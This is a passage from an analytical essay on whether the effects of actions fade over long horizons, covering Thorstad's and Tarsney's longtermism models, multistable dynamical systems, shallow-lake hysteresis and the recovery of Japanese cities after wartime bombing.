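For example, an action might have a one in a trillion chance of adding a trillion lives to the far future, a one in ten trillion chance of adding ten trillion, and so on. Each possibility contributes one expected life. The total is infinite if the effect has no upper limit, and 5 lives if the largest possible effect is 10<sup>16</sup> lives. But suppose the chance of adding a trillion lives is one in ten quadrillion, and each tenfold increase in size makes the effect 20 times less likely. The possibilities then contribute 1/10,000 of a life, 1/20,000,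 1/40,000 and so on, and the total is 1/5,000 of a life even if there is no upper limit.

Thorstad illustrates rapid diminution with a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the value of ten lives. The chance of an effect worth more than 50 lives is then below one in a million, and astronomically large effects add almost nothing to the expected value. He does not claim that a bell curve is always the right model. He argues for rapid diminution from what he calls persistence scepticism, the view that most actions have no large and lasting impact. He bases that view on historical studies.

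Unlike most claims in the debate, this one is partly about actual differences. If wars and disasters usually have little lasting effect on prosperity or population, then their effects really have faded, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. But the evidence is about typical actions, and a person trying to affect the far future will not choose a typical action.

### Good and bad effects may cancel

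Thorstad's other reason is that possible good and bad effects cancel out in expectation, which he calls "washing out". For example, a driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, but might also hit her main opponent. He argues that if our probabilities start out symmetric around zero, weak evidence should move them only a little.

In a footnote he adapts a model by the economists Gabaix and Laibson to show how little. Let U be the true value of an act. Before seeing any forecast, we think that U is probably near zero, with a variance of σ<sub>U</sub><sup>2</sup>. A forecast then gives the value s, which is U plus a random error with a variance of σ<sub>ε</sub><sup>2</sup>. If both follow a bell curve, the expected value of the act after the forecast is D × s, where

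D = 1 / (1 + σ<sub>ε</sub><sup>2</sup>/σ<sub>U</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Suppose that the true values of acts have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 lives. If the forecast's error also has a standard deviation of 10, D is a half, and we should expect an act forecast to save 100 lives to save 50. If the error has a standard deviation of 100, D is 1/101, and we should expect an act with the same forecast to save about one.

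The uncertainty left after the forecast has a variance of (1 − D)σ<sub>U</sub><sup>2</sup>. In the example with the poor forecast, its standard deviation is still about 9.95, almost the same as before. We expect the act to save about one life, but its actual effect may well be 10 lives saved or 10 lives lost. A small D therefore shows that the forecast is poor, but not whether the act will matter.

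Thorstad offers several reasons for expecting a small D in the far future. Studies of forecasts 20 or 30 years ahead show mixed accuracy, and he knows of none that test forecasts over centuries outside some narrow scientific fields. Many economists and risk analysts refuse to make such forecasts. The overall value of a period also depends on health, education, population and much else, so it is harder to predict than any one of them. Tarsney is less pessimistic about some of the same evidence. He notes that in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the accuracy of expert predictions declined towards chance over several years but stayed significantly above it.

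A goal like the council's avoids the problem of many dimensions because it concerns a single quantity. It may also avoid the symmetric starting point. Thorstad accepts that complete symmetry may be wrong under complex cluelessness, where we have evidence on both sides and don't know how to weigh it. For a city, we may know quite well which direction an effect will take. Losing the water supply, for example, is much more likely to reduce the population than to increase it.

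### Errors that grow with the horizon

The formula for D does not include time, but forecasting errors usually grow with the horizon. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to time and D is 0.5 for effects 100 years away, then D is about 0.09 for effects 1,000 years away and about 0.01 for those 10,000 years away.

If an act appears to bring the same benefit every year, its expected value, measured in years of full benefit, is the sum of these weights. The sum is about 69 over the first 100 years, 240 over the first 1,000, 460 over the first 10,000 and 920 over the first million. It grows more and more slowly but without limit, so a benefit that appeared to last for ever would still have infinite expected value.

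If the variance instead grows with the square of time, and D is again a half at 100 years, the total never exceeds 157 years, and only about 10 of those come from after year 1,000. If the variance grows as a power of time, the total has a limit only when that power is greater than one. Whether effects fade fast enough to make the far future unimportant can therefore depend on exactly how fast forecasts get worse. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts with horizons of more than a century, so nobody can simply look up that rate.

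This way of modelling ignorance suits effects that drift, such as those of a slightly better school system. It suits persistent states less well, because forecasting can become easier once the world has entered one. It is hard to predict whether a species on the edge of extinction will survive the next decade, but if it dies out, we can be almost certain that it will still be extinct in 10,000 years.

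### Tarsney's model of nullifying events

Tarsney's model is designed for persistent states. In it, an attempt to make a lasting difference must meet four conditions. The state it aims for must be better than the alternative (importance). The attempt must be able to change the probability that the world enters that state (tractability). The state must last once reached (persistence), and the alternative must also last if the attempt fails (complement persistence).

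People easily forget the last of these. If a campaigner wins a constitutional right that a country keeps for 1,000 years, but the country would have adopted the same right 20 years later anyway, the campaign made a difference for only 20 years.

The model treats both kinds of persistence the same way. Tarsney compares a $1 million grant for public health with a $1 million grant for reducing the risk of human extinction, and counts the second grant's benefits only from 1,000 years from now onward. A negative nullifying event, such as a later war that destroys civilisation, ends the good state even if the grant succeeded. A positive one, such as the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth, brings the good state about even if the grant failed. After the first event of either kind, whether the grant worked no longer matters in expectation.

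If these events occur at a constant average rate of r per year, the probability that none has happened by time t is e<sup>−rt</sup>. In the steady-state version, humanity stays in the solar system and each year of its existence has the same value v. The expected value of the longtermist grant is

p × v × ∫ e<sup>−rt</sup> dt

where p is the amount by which the grant raises the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years. In the cubic-growth version, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars it can reach grows roughly with the cube of time, and the value of each year grows with it.

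Tarsney chooses most of the numbers to be unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if all of humanity spent 1,000 years working only on its survival, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A grant of $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He also assumes that each settled star supports 300 million people whose lives are as good as happy lives today, a scenario he calls "Space Opera". The table gives the expected value of the longtermist grant as a multiple of the value of the health grant.

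| Nullifying events per year (r) | Average wait for the first event | Steady state | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.00000001 | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

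With cubic growth, the longtermist grant has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or one event every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks it plausible, but hardly obvious, that the true rate is lower than this. In the steady state, r must be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years, a requirement he considers extremely demanding. But that threshold is very sensitive to the other numbers. If p is 10<sup>−10</sup> and the solar system eventually supports 100 times as much value as it does today, the threshold rises to 0.006, or one event every 170 years.

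The effects fade at the same rate in both versions. When r is 0.0001, the grant's effect has a 90 per cent chance of remaining intact after 1,000 years, 37 per cent after 10,000 and less than 1 in 20,000 after 100,000. The grant does better under cubic growth because, for the first 30,000 years, the stakes rise faster than the effect fades. Over some range of r, each tenfold reduction multiplies the total by 10,000, since the effect lasts ten times as long and reaches a thousand times as many stars.

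The stakes of a goal about one city don't grow in this way, so only the fading matters for the council. If nullifying events come once a century on average, a difference has a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting 500 years. The chance is 61 per cent if they come once every 1,000 years, and 93 per cent at Tarsney's threshold rate of 0.000135 a year. An effect that barely lasts long enough to matter in his cubic model would be close to permanent for the council.

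Tarsney also argues that we shouldn't rely on a single guess for r. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001. The chance that an effect survives 1,000 years is almost zero at the higher rate and about 90 per cent at the lower one, so the overall chance is about 45 per cent. Using the average rate of about 0.005 would wrongly give 0.6 per cent. If an effect has already lasted for centuries, r is probably low, so the chance we should assign to an event ending it in the following year falls over time, even if the true rate never changes.

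This makes the longtermist grant look much better. Suppose we give cubic growth a probability of one in a thousand and, if growth is cubic, give an r of 10<sup>−6</sup> or less a probability of one in a thousand. The grant is then worth at least 47 times the health grant. But nearly all of that value depends on both conditions holding, which has a probability of one in a million, on top of the 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> chance that the grant makes any difference. Tarsney is uneasy about basing decisions on such small probabilities. He also expects r to be higher for attempts to reform institutions or change social values than for attempts to prevent extinction, because later generations can more easily undo such changes or make them anyway.

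### What could survive a billion years

Some longtermist calculations count people who might live a billion or more years from now. We have several reasons to doubt that our actions could have a useful expected effect on these people, and some are unrelated to fading.

One doubt is that an action's effects may be infinite. If the universe lasts for ever, random fluctuations may keep producing new galaxies, and our actions today would affect what happens in them. Almost every action would then have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Even a 0.1 per cent chance that the universe is like this leaves the expected value undefined. This is a serious problem for anyone who adds up all the consequences of an action, but it doesn't show that effects fade, because in such a universe the differences an action makes would never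 end. The problem disappears for a goal with a deadline, such as year 500.

We may also doubt whether we can tell if an action's far-future effects are good or bad, which is a version of complex cluelessness. It is easy to make up a calculation in which something terrible helps the far future. Suppose that humanity faces a 2 per cent risk of extinction each century, and so has a 13.3 per cent chance of surviving the next 10,000 years. Suppose also that a nuclear war would have a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but would otherwise frighten the survivors into reducing the risk to 1.9 per cent per century. The war would then raise the chance of survival to 14.0 per cent. Hardly anyone would start a war because of this calculation, but it is difficult to say why we should trust similar calculations that support more attractive policies. Even if the good and bad possibilities were nearly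 balanced, the direction would still matter. With trillions of lives at stake, there is a great deal of expected value in a 50.1 per cent chance of a good result against a 49.9 per cent chance of a bad one.

The remaining doubt is whether the effects of today's actions fade. An action today can make a chosen difference in a billion years only if the chain of causes between them never breaks. If the chain has a 50 per cent chance of breaking each century, the chance that it lasts a billion years is about 1 in 10<sup>3,000,000</sup>. Even if humanity gets through its dangerous early period and the chance of a break is then only 1 per cent per million years, the chance that the chain lasts another billion years is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004 per cent.

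A break rate of 1 per cent per million years is an r of about 0.00000001, the last row of the table. At that rate, Tarsney's longtermist grant narrowly beats the health grant even in the steady state, where he assumes the Earth becomes uninhabitable after 500 million years. An effect can therefore be almost certain to disappear before year one billion and still have nearly all its expected value in the far future.

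Both survival figures assume that the chance of a break is constant and known. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that it is 1 per cent per million years, but allow a 1 per cent chance that it is a hundred times lower. The overall chance of lasting a billion years is then about 0.9 per cent, roughly 200 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

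The true rate could also change. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first million years and halves in each million years after that, the effect has about a 98 per cent chance of never ending. In general, an effect has some chance of lasting for ever if the risks in all future periods add up to a finite total. Some people expect risks to fall once humanity has settled other planets. Tarsney finds this plausible but speculative, and notes that people a century ago could not have imagined most of the dangers that worry us now. He keeps the rate constant partly for simplicity and partly to make his assumptions unfavourable to longtermism.

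Some states need no luck to continue, so the picture of a chain may be misleading. It implies that something fortunate must happen in every period to keep the effect going, which is true of a family business or a political movement. But the large dinosaurs have been extinct for 66 million years, and no further events were needed to keep them extinct.

### What a much better forecaster could change

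Tarsney's distinction between lack of control and lack of knowledge also applies to persistence. We may lack control over whether a difference lasts, because powerful forces would undo it whatever we did or because the same change would soon have happened anyway. Or some differences might last for a very long time, but we might not know which ones, or the exact steps that would make them last. For example, an institution may be easy to shape for a few years and then almost impossible to change, and reformers may not recognise those years in time to act. The value of r doesn't distinguish lack of control from lack of knowledge, because the model contains only one set of probabilities, which could be objective chances or a measure of our evidence.

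The difference matters for a planner that can forecast much better than any human. Cancellation through ignorance would largely disappear, because as forecast error shrinks, D approaches 1 and the planner can take its forecasts almost at face value. Complex cluelessness would shrink too, at least where it comes from missing facts about causes.

Thorstad discusses another limit of this kind, which he calls option unawareness. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness on exactly the right days might greatly improve the long-term future. No donor could find those children, so he argues that this option shouldn't count when we judge what a donor ought to do. A planner that could find such options would have many more actions to choose from, and rapid diminution would be a weaker objection in its case. If one action in a million has large and lasting effects, someone who chooses at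 random will almost never pick it, but a planner that can recognise it can pick it every time.

Other kinds of fading would remain even with good forecasts. A population that returns to its usual level after a shock does so whether or not anyone predicted it. A good forecast also cannot make a change last longer if other people were about to make the same change. Chaos would still limit prediction, as would chance if some events are truly random.

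These limits apply to particular actions, and a better forecaster could often choose a different one. If the city's population recovers from small losses, the planner could look for a change large enough to prevent recovery, or alter a slow variable such as the depth of the harbour. If other people are about to pass a law, it could work on something that nobody else will do. Tarsney's calculation also assumes that nullifying events are independent of which grant the agent chooses. But a planner that foresaw such an event might be able to prevent it, and how quickly the planner's effects faded would then depend partly on its own decisions.

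## What decides between several stable end states

If a system has several stable states, a goal about the distant future usually depends on which of them the system ends up in. An outcome with few possible values can still have many causes. A tossed coin has only two resting positions, but which one it reaches depends on the exact push of the thumb, the height of the hand and the bounce off the table. Wagemakers (2025), in *The Basins Zoo*, uses the coin to introduce a catalogue of systems with several stable states, including models of competing species, economic geography and the British power grid.

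### Two ports and a ridge

Suppose that merchants can use either the city's port or a rival port along the coast. Each merchant prefers the port that the others use, because that is where the ships, warehouses and buyers are. Let x measure the balance of trade, with x = 1 when the city has won the trade and x = −1 when its rival has. A simple model of this is

dx/dt = x − x<sup>3</sup>

When x is close to 0, x<sup>3</sup> is negligible, so dx/dt is almost equal to x and any displacement from 0 grows exponentially. The growth stops at 1 and −1, where x and x<sup>3</sup> cancel. Both points are attractors, because a small displacement from either one shrinks. The boundary between their basins is the point x = 0.

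If the city starts with a tiny lead, at x = 0.01, it reaches 0.5 after about 4 units of time and 0.99 after about 6.6. If it starts at −0.01, it ends up at −1, so the gap between the two histories grows from 0.02 to 2. Histories that start at 0.01 and 1.99 begin 99 times as far apart as those two, but both end at 1. A smaller lead only delays the result, by about 2.3 units of time for each tenfold reduction, so even a lead of one millionth takes the city to 1.

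Near the ridge between two basins, early shocks matter most because they have had time to grow. This is the reverse of the city with yearly shocks, where the latest shocks mattered most because the earlier ones had faded. Near the ridge, a push three units of time after the start has a twentieth of the effect of an equal push at the start. A goal about which port dominates in year 500 may therefore depend on a few ships in year 1 and hardly at all on much larger events in year 400.

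### Three ways to combine many causes

How many causes matter depends on how they combine. Suppose 10,001 yes-or-no events decide which port wins, and each is equally likely to go either way. A rule that turns such inputs into one of two outcomes is a Boolean function. *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) defines the influence of an input as the probability that changing it alone would change the outcome, when all the inputs are random.

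Under the simplest rule, one input determines the end state. For example, a king grants one of the ports a monopoly, and nothing the merchants do makes a difference. The king's decision has an influence of 1 and every other input has 0.

Under majority rule, an input is decisive only if the other 10,000 split exactly evenly. The probability of this is the number of ways to choose 5,000 inputs out of 10,000, divided by 2<sup>10,000</sup>, which is about 0.008.

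Under parity, the city wins if the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one input switches that number between odd and even, so every input is always decisive.

The last column of the table shows what happens if each input has a 1 per cent chance of changing after the first result.

| Rule | Influence of one input | Sum of all influences | Chance that the outcome changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input decides | 1 for that input, 0 for the rest | 1 | 1% |
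| Majority | 0.008 | about 80 | 6.4% |
| Parity | 1 | 10,001 | 50% |

All three rules have the same two outcomes with the same probabilities, so a planner can learn almost nothing about the size of the footprint from the number of outcomes. According to *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), the variance of the outcome never exceeds the sum of the influences. If the two outcomes are equally likely, that sum is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only when a single input decides the outcome.

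A result from the same work partly supports the reply to the widening argument. It covers rules under which changing any input from no to yes can help the city but never harm it. Among these rules, majority has the largest sum of influences. That sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so the average influence of an input must fall as inputs are added. With a million and one inputs, the average is at most about 0.0008. This limit does not apply to parity, because under parity another yes can help or harm the city, depending on all the other inputs.

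An input with little influence can still matter if many others are likely to change with it. A typical majority is 5,050 to 4,951, which no single change can reverse but 50 changes can. The computer scientists Ben-Or and Linial therefore defined the influence of a set of inputs as the probability that the outcome is still undecided after every input outside the set has been set at random. Under majority rule, a set of 200 inputs, or 2 per cent of the total, has an influence of about 96 per cent. A war that changes 200 merchants' choices therefore probably matters, even though a single merchant's choice hardly does.

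Influence also depends on how close the odds are to even. If each input favours the city with a probability of 51 per cent instead of 50, the influence of a single input under majority rule falls from 0.008 to about 0.001. At 60 per cent, it is less than 1 in 10<sup>90</sup>. Individual choices then hardly affect the result, but whatever tilted the odds, such as a deeper harbour, matters a great deal. Under a parity rule, every input still has an influence of 1.

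*Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) describes the "Majority is Stablest" theorem. Under this theorem, among rules in which no single input has a large influence, majority is the least likely to change its outcome after small random changes to the inputs. An outcome that depends a little on every input can therefore be fairly robust, but less so than one that depends on a single secure input.

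Real outcomes rarely follow one of these rules exactly. Competition between ports is close to majority rule, since each merchant helps the port he uses. The identity of someone born centuries from now is more like parity, since almost any earlier change would alter it.

### Tangled boundaries

With the two ports, an observer who can measure the starting balance to within 0.01 will be unsure of the result only for starting points within 0.01 of zero. These make up 1 per cent of the starting points between −1 and 1, and halving the measurement error halves this share.

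In other systems, the boundary is a fractal, a shape that stays intricate however much you magnify it. Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán (2009), in *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*, illustrate this with a rectangle of starting points divided into seven vertical strips. In one step, strips 1 and 5 leave the rectangle on the left and go to one attractor, while strips 3 and 7 leave on the right and go to the other. The system stretches strips 2, 4 and 6 back across the whole rectangle, so each divides into seven thinner strips in the same way at the next step. If the strips are equally wide, only 0.02 per cent of the starting points are still undecided after ten steps, but they lie in 59,049 separate strips, each with one outcome on its left and the other on its right.

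Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983), who included the mathematician James Yorke and the physicist Edward Ott, found a way to measure how much such a boundary limits prediction. Let f be the share of starting points whose final state is uncertain when the measurement error is ε. Then

f(ε) ∝ ε<sup>α</sup>

where α is the uncertainty exponent. To estimate it, a researcher picks a starting point, computes where it ends up, and does the same for two points a distance ε to either side. If all three reach the same attractor, the starting point counts as certain. Repeating this for many points and many sizes of error shows how fast f falls as ε gets smaller. The exponent also equals the number of dimensions of the space minus the dimension of the boundary, which for a fractal need not be a whole number.

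A smooth boundary has an exponent of 1. One system that Grebogi and colleagues studied has two variables, two attractors and a boundary of dimension 1.8, so its exponent is 0.2. To halve the share of unpredictable starting points, an observer must reduce the error by a factor of 2<sup>1/0.2</sup>, or 32. If 40 per cent of starting points are unpredictable at first, reaching 10 per cent takes about 1,000 times the precision, and reaching 5 per cent takes about 33,000 times. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) describes a slightly worse case in a model of connected nerve cells, where cutting the unpredictable share to a tenth takes about 400,000 times the precision.

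In more extreme cases, three or more basins all share one boundary, so an observer who can't decide between two outcomes near that boundary can't rule out the others either. In other cases, a basin is riddled, meaning that every point in it has points of another basin arbitrarily close to it. The exponent is then 0, so better measurement doesn't improve prediction at all. Aguirre and colleagues report that scientists were suspicious of this idea when it appeared in 1992 but have since found riddled basins in many systems, including electrical circuits.

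McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) expected fractal boundaries to be common in typical systems. Their evidence came from equations, and mapping the basins of a society would be much harder. The exponent also doesn't give the total amount of uncertainty. A system with a hundred smooth boundaries has the same exponent as a system with one, but about a hundred times as many uncertain starting points. *Basin entropy* (2016) makes this criticism and proposes another measure.

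The exponent describes how well an observer can predict the outcome. Each starting point still leads to exactly one attractor, so near a tangled boundary the outcome depends on details too fine for anyone to measure. A goal there depends on a very large part of the world, although a planner can do little with most of it. If the starting point is deep inside a basin, the shape of a distant boundary doesn't affect the outcome.

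### Escape by noise

A system that has settled into one basin may not stay there. Suppose storms, bankruptcies and lucky voyages keep nudging the balance of trade between the ports. The model then needs a random term of strength D, which would add 2D to the variance of x per unit of time if nothing pushed the system back. The balance usually fluctuates around 1, but occasionally a run of bad luck carries it over the ridge.

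It helps to picture the system as a ball on a landscape of height V(x) = x<sup>4</sup>/4 − x<sup>2</sup>/2, which has the same slopes as the original model. The valley floors are at 1 and −1, and the ridge between them is 1/4 higher. For weak noise, Kramers' formula gives the mean time before the ball crosses into the other valley:

T ≈ 2π / √(V″(1) × |V″(0)|) × e<sup>ΔV/D</sup>

Here ΔV is the height of the ridge above the valley floor, and V″ is the curvature of the landscape, which is 2 at the floor and −1 at the ridge, so the factor in front of the exponential is about 4.4. Halving D from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the exponent from 5 to 10 and the mean stay from about 660 units of time to about 98,000.

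Ordinary fluctuations in trade change much less. Their standard deviation falls from about 0.16 to about 0.11, so someone watching the port would see slightly steadier trade and could easily miss that the city's dominance would now last almost 150 times as long on average.

Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, describes an argument that explains the exponential. In any stretch of time, the noise has a small chance p of carrying the system out of its basin. Otherwise the system falls back towards the valley floor, and the failed attempt has no effect on later ones. Escape takes 1/p stretches on average. Since p shrinks exponentially as the noise gets weaker or the ridge gets higher, the mean stay grows exponentially. The argument also implies that escapes occur at a constant rate of 1/T, however long the system has already stayed, like the nullifying events in Tarsney's model. If the unit of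 time is a year, the city has about a 47 per cent chance of keeping its trade without interruption for 500 years at the higher noise level, and about 99.5 per cent at the lower one.

If the horizon is much longer than T, the trade will probably have crossed from port to port many times. The expected outcome then no longer depends on which valley the trade started in, but on the relative depth of the valleys. If the city's valley were 0.1 deeper than its rival's and had the same shape, the trade would spend about 55 times as long there at the lower noise level.

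A real landscape would have many dimensions and perhaps several passes between the valleys. Berglund reports that weak noise nearly always drives a system out over the lowest pass. A planner who wants to keep a system in its valley could therefore work on raising the lowest pass and ignore the others, at least until that pass is higher than the next one.

All of this assumes that shocks follow a bell curve. If very large shocks are more common, a single one can push the system over the ridge, and the formula no longer holds. *Escape by jumps and diffusion by α-stable noise across the barrier* (2023) examines this kind of noise and finds that the mean stay depends on the width of the valley but not on the steepness of its sides. The mean stay is also far less sensitive to the size of the shocks. If the chance of a shock larger than s falls in proportion to 1/s<sup>1.5</sup>, halving every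 shock makes the mean stay only about 2.8 times as long. With bell-curve noise, halving every shock divides D by four, which would lengthen a mean stay of 660 to about 2 billion.

A stronger restoring force therefore protects well against many small shocks, but it may do little against a single enormous one. If pandemics and wars are shocks of this kind, a long-term goal still depends on whether they happen, however quickly the city recovers from ordinary trouble.

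### What keeps an attractor in existence

Noise moves a system between stable states, but a stable state can also disappear. Suppose that h is the city's natural advantage over its rival, such as the greater depth of its harbour. The model becomes

dx/dt = x − x<sup>3</sup> + h

h is a slow variable. If the harbour silts up over the centuries, h falls below zero and works against the city. The balance of trade is at rest only where x<sup>3</sup> − x equals h. This curve has a peak of about 0.385 at x = −0.577 and a trough of about −0.385 at x = 0.577. If h lies between these values, there are three resting points: two stable states and the ridge between them. As h falls towards −0.385, the city's stable state and the ridge move towards each other. When h falls below −0.385, both vanish and only the rival's stable state is left.

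| h | City's stable state | Ridge | Time for half of a small displacement to fade | Mean stay when D is 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 98,000 |
| −0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2,700 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 150 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.81 | too short for the formula |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 3.7 | too short for the formula |
| below −0.385 | none | none | | |

The danger can grow greatly while trade falls only a little. As h falls from 0 to −0.2, the city's position slips only from 1 to 0.88, but the mean stay becomes more than 600 times shorter. The slow variable also determines how large a passing shock must be to change the outcome. A sudden loss of 1 is needed to push the trade over the ridge when h is 0, but a loss of 0.45 is enough when h is −0.3.

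Recovery slows near the threshold because the slope that pushes the system back becomes flatter. When h is −0.38, a small displacement takes more than ten times as long to fade as when h is 0. If shocks keep arriving, slower recovery also makes the yearly figures vary more widely and each year more like the one before. In principle, an observer could detect these changes before the collapse.

If h drops just below −0.385, the trade moves to the rival port, where x is about −1.15. If the city then dredges its harbour until h is back at 0, x rises only to −1, because the rival's stable state still exists and the merchants are already there. Without some other push, the city has to raise h above 0.385 to get its trade back. This is called hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on the past values of a condition as well as its present value.

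The trade can survive a brief dip below the threshold. If h is only 0.001 beyond the threshold, the trade takes about 75 units of time to drift through the region where the stable state used to be. If the dredgers restore the harbour early enough in that period, the stable state reappears and the trade returns to it.

### Shallow lakes

Ecologists have looked for this behaviour in shallow lakes, which can be clear and full of plants or murky with algae. The slow variable is the supply of nutrients, mainly phosphorus and nitrogen. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes the feedbacks that stabilise each state. In a clear lake, plants hold the sediment down, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. In a murky lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, so waves and feeding fish stir up the bare sediment. Fish also eat the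 tiny animals, which have no plants to hide in, and the algae multiply.

In *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) report that Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its plants in the late 1960s, when its phosphorus concentration was above 0.20 milligrams per litre. The plants came back only after the concentration had fallen below 0.10. At 0.15, the lake's condition therefore depended on whether the concentration was rising or falling.

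Between the two thresholds, a passing event can have a lasting effect because the clear and murky states are both stable. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* uses a computer model in which cutting the water plants once may push a clear lake into the murky state. *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* (2008) suggests that managers can try to switch a murky lake back to clear by intervening in the food web when the nutrient supply is well between the thresholds. If the supply is clearly above the upper threshold, it recommends reducing the nutrients instead. The clear state is not stable at that level, so a forced switch would not last.

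It is unclear how common such lakes are. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They also simulated lakes with and without two stable states to see how the data would differ. If there were two states, averaging over more years should separate the lakes into a clear group and a murky group, and nutrients alone should not become better at predicting the amount of algae. In the real data, no such groups appeared, and nutrients became a better predictor. Among the 99 lakes with five years of records, phosphorus and nitrogen explained about 71 per cent of the variance in a measure of algae in single years and about 84 per cent in five-year averages.

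This is a serious challenge, because shallow lakes are the standard example of alternative stable states in nature. It makes it hard to believe that most shallow lakes have two stable states, though a particular lake could still show hysteresis. Lake Veluwe is also only one lake, and Ibelings and colleagues acknowledge that field data alone could not formally establish cause and effect. *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis* gives some experimental support to the proposed mechanism. In that experiment, stronger feedback between organisms and their environment made an ecosystem's response to changing conditions more abrupt and seemingly more dependent on its past.

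The evidence on warning signs is also mixed. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes an experiment in which the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake. Before the food web shifted, measurements of it varied more widely and successive readings became more alike, as the theory of slower recovery predicts. But *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* tested such signals on long records from nine lakes and found that most performed poorly. Many of the sudden changes ecologists had accepted as shifts between states did not meet the criteria for crossing a threshold of this kind. A planner therefore can't count on seeing slower recovery before a stable state disappears.

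Under the two accounts of lakes, a goal such as keeping a lake clear in 50 years' time depends on different amounts of the world. If Davidson and colleagues are right, the lake's average clarity depends mostly on nutrient levels over the last few years, and its earlier history hardly matters. If the lake has two stable states, nutrients still matter, but a storm or a round of mowing decades earlier might matter too.

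### When the footprint gets smaller

In the ports example, a planner may be able to replace 10,001 merchants with a few quantities: the city's natural advantage, the height of the ridge and the chance of a very large shock. This works if the trade is well inside the city's basin and the mean stay there is much longer than the planner's horizon. A goal about which port dominates then no longer depends on the individual merchants.

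The same model gives the opposite result if the trade starts close to the ridge, because almost any early event could then be decisive. The result also reverses if h is close to the threshold, where small shocks are enough to end the city's dominance. A goal can therefore have a small footprint in one century and a large one in the next, even if the goal doesn't change.

The footprint also includes whatever determines the slow variables, as with the three numbers that summarised the city's population. A lake's phosphorus level depends on farming and sewage treatment, and a harbour's depth depends on how much silt the river carries. The planner has much less to track only if these causes are stable or easy to measure.

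A condition that changes too slowly to matter over a short period may decide the outcome over a longer one. Suppose silt reduces h by 0.001 a year, starting from 0, and D is 0.025. After 50 years h is −0.05, the mean stay is still about 15,000 years, and the chance that the city has lost its trade is well under 1 per cent. After 200 years the mean stay has fallen to about 150 years, so the trade will probably be gone long before year 385, when the city's stable state disappears. A planner with a 50-year goal could therefore leave the river out of its model, but one with a 500-year goal would have to include the river and whatever determines how much silt it carries.

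## Historical and laboratory evidence on which effects last

Wars, trade routes and long-running experiments on bacteria give some evidence of how effects fade. The most useful cases involve a large, temporary shock that hit some places and spared others for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Researchers also need an estimate of what would have happened without the shock.

### Japanese cities after the bombing

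American aircraft bombed 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, mostly in its last five months, and destroyed about half the built-up area of the median target. About 80 per cent of Japan's larger cities escaped almost unharmed, often for reasons that had little to do with their economies. The Americans spared Kyoto because of its historical importance, Sapporo was largely out of range, and cloud over Kokura led the crew carrying the second atomic bomb to drop it on Nagasaki instead.

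Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), used the bombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War to test whether a temporary shock permanently changes a city's size. They measured the size of 303 cities by their share of the national population and estimated how much of the change between 1940 and 1947 had reversed by 1960. To isolate the effect of the bombs, they used only the part of the wartime change predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings. If shocks to city size were permanent, the recovery would be 0 per cent. Their estimate was 105 per cent, so the typical city had regained its former relative size within 15 years of the end of the war.

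A bombed city's return to its old population is weaker evidence that the effects of the bombing faded than it seems, because ordinary growth can produce the same result. Suppose a city of 300,000 is growing by 2 per cent a year, loses a fifth of its people in an air raid, and then keeps growing at the same rate. It passes 300,000 again after about 11 years, but it always remains a fifth smaller than it would have been without the raid. Ordinary growth could also explain why Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Using shares of the national population accounts for national growth, but not for cities that were already growing faster than the rest. If the bombers happened to hit such cities, the cities would have regained their shares through growth that would have happened anyway.

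Davis and Weinstein therefore repeated the calculation, accounting for each city's growth between 1925 and 1940. By this stricter standard, cities had recovered 76 per cent of the loss by 1960 and 103 per cent by 1965. If the recovery to 1960 was steady, about a tenth of the remaining gap closed each year, the same rate as in the model city with yearly shocks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 1965 figure runs from about 71 to 135 per cent, so more than a quarter of the loss could still have remained.

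These estimates are averages over many cities. They are evidence that the expected difference faded, but a particular city may still have ended up larger or smaller than it would have been without the bombing.

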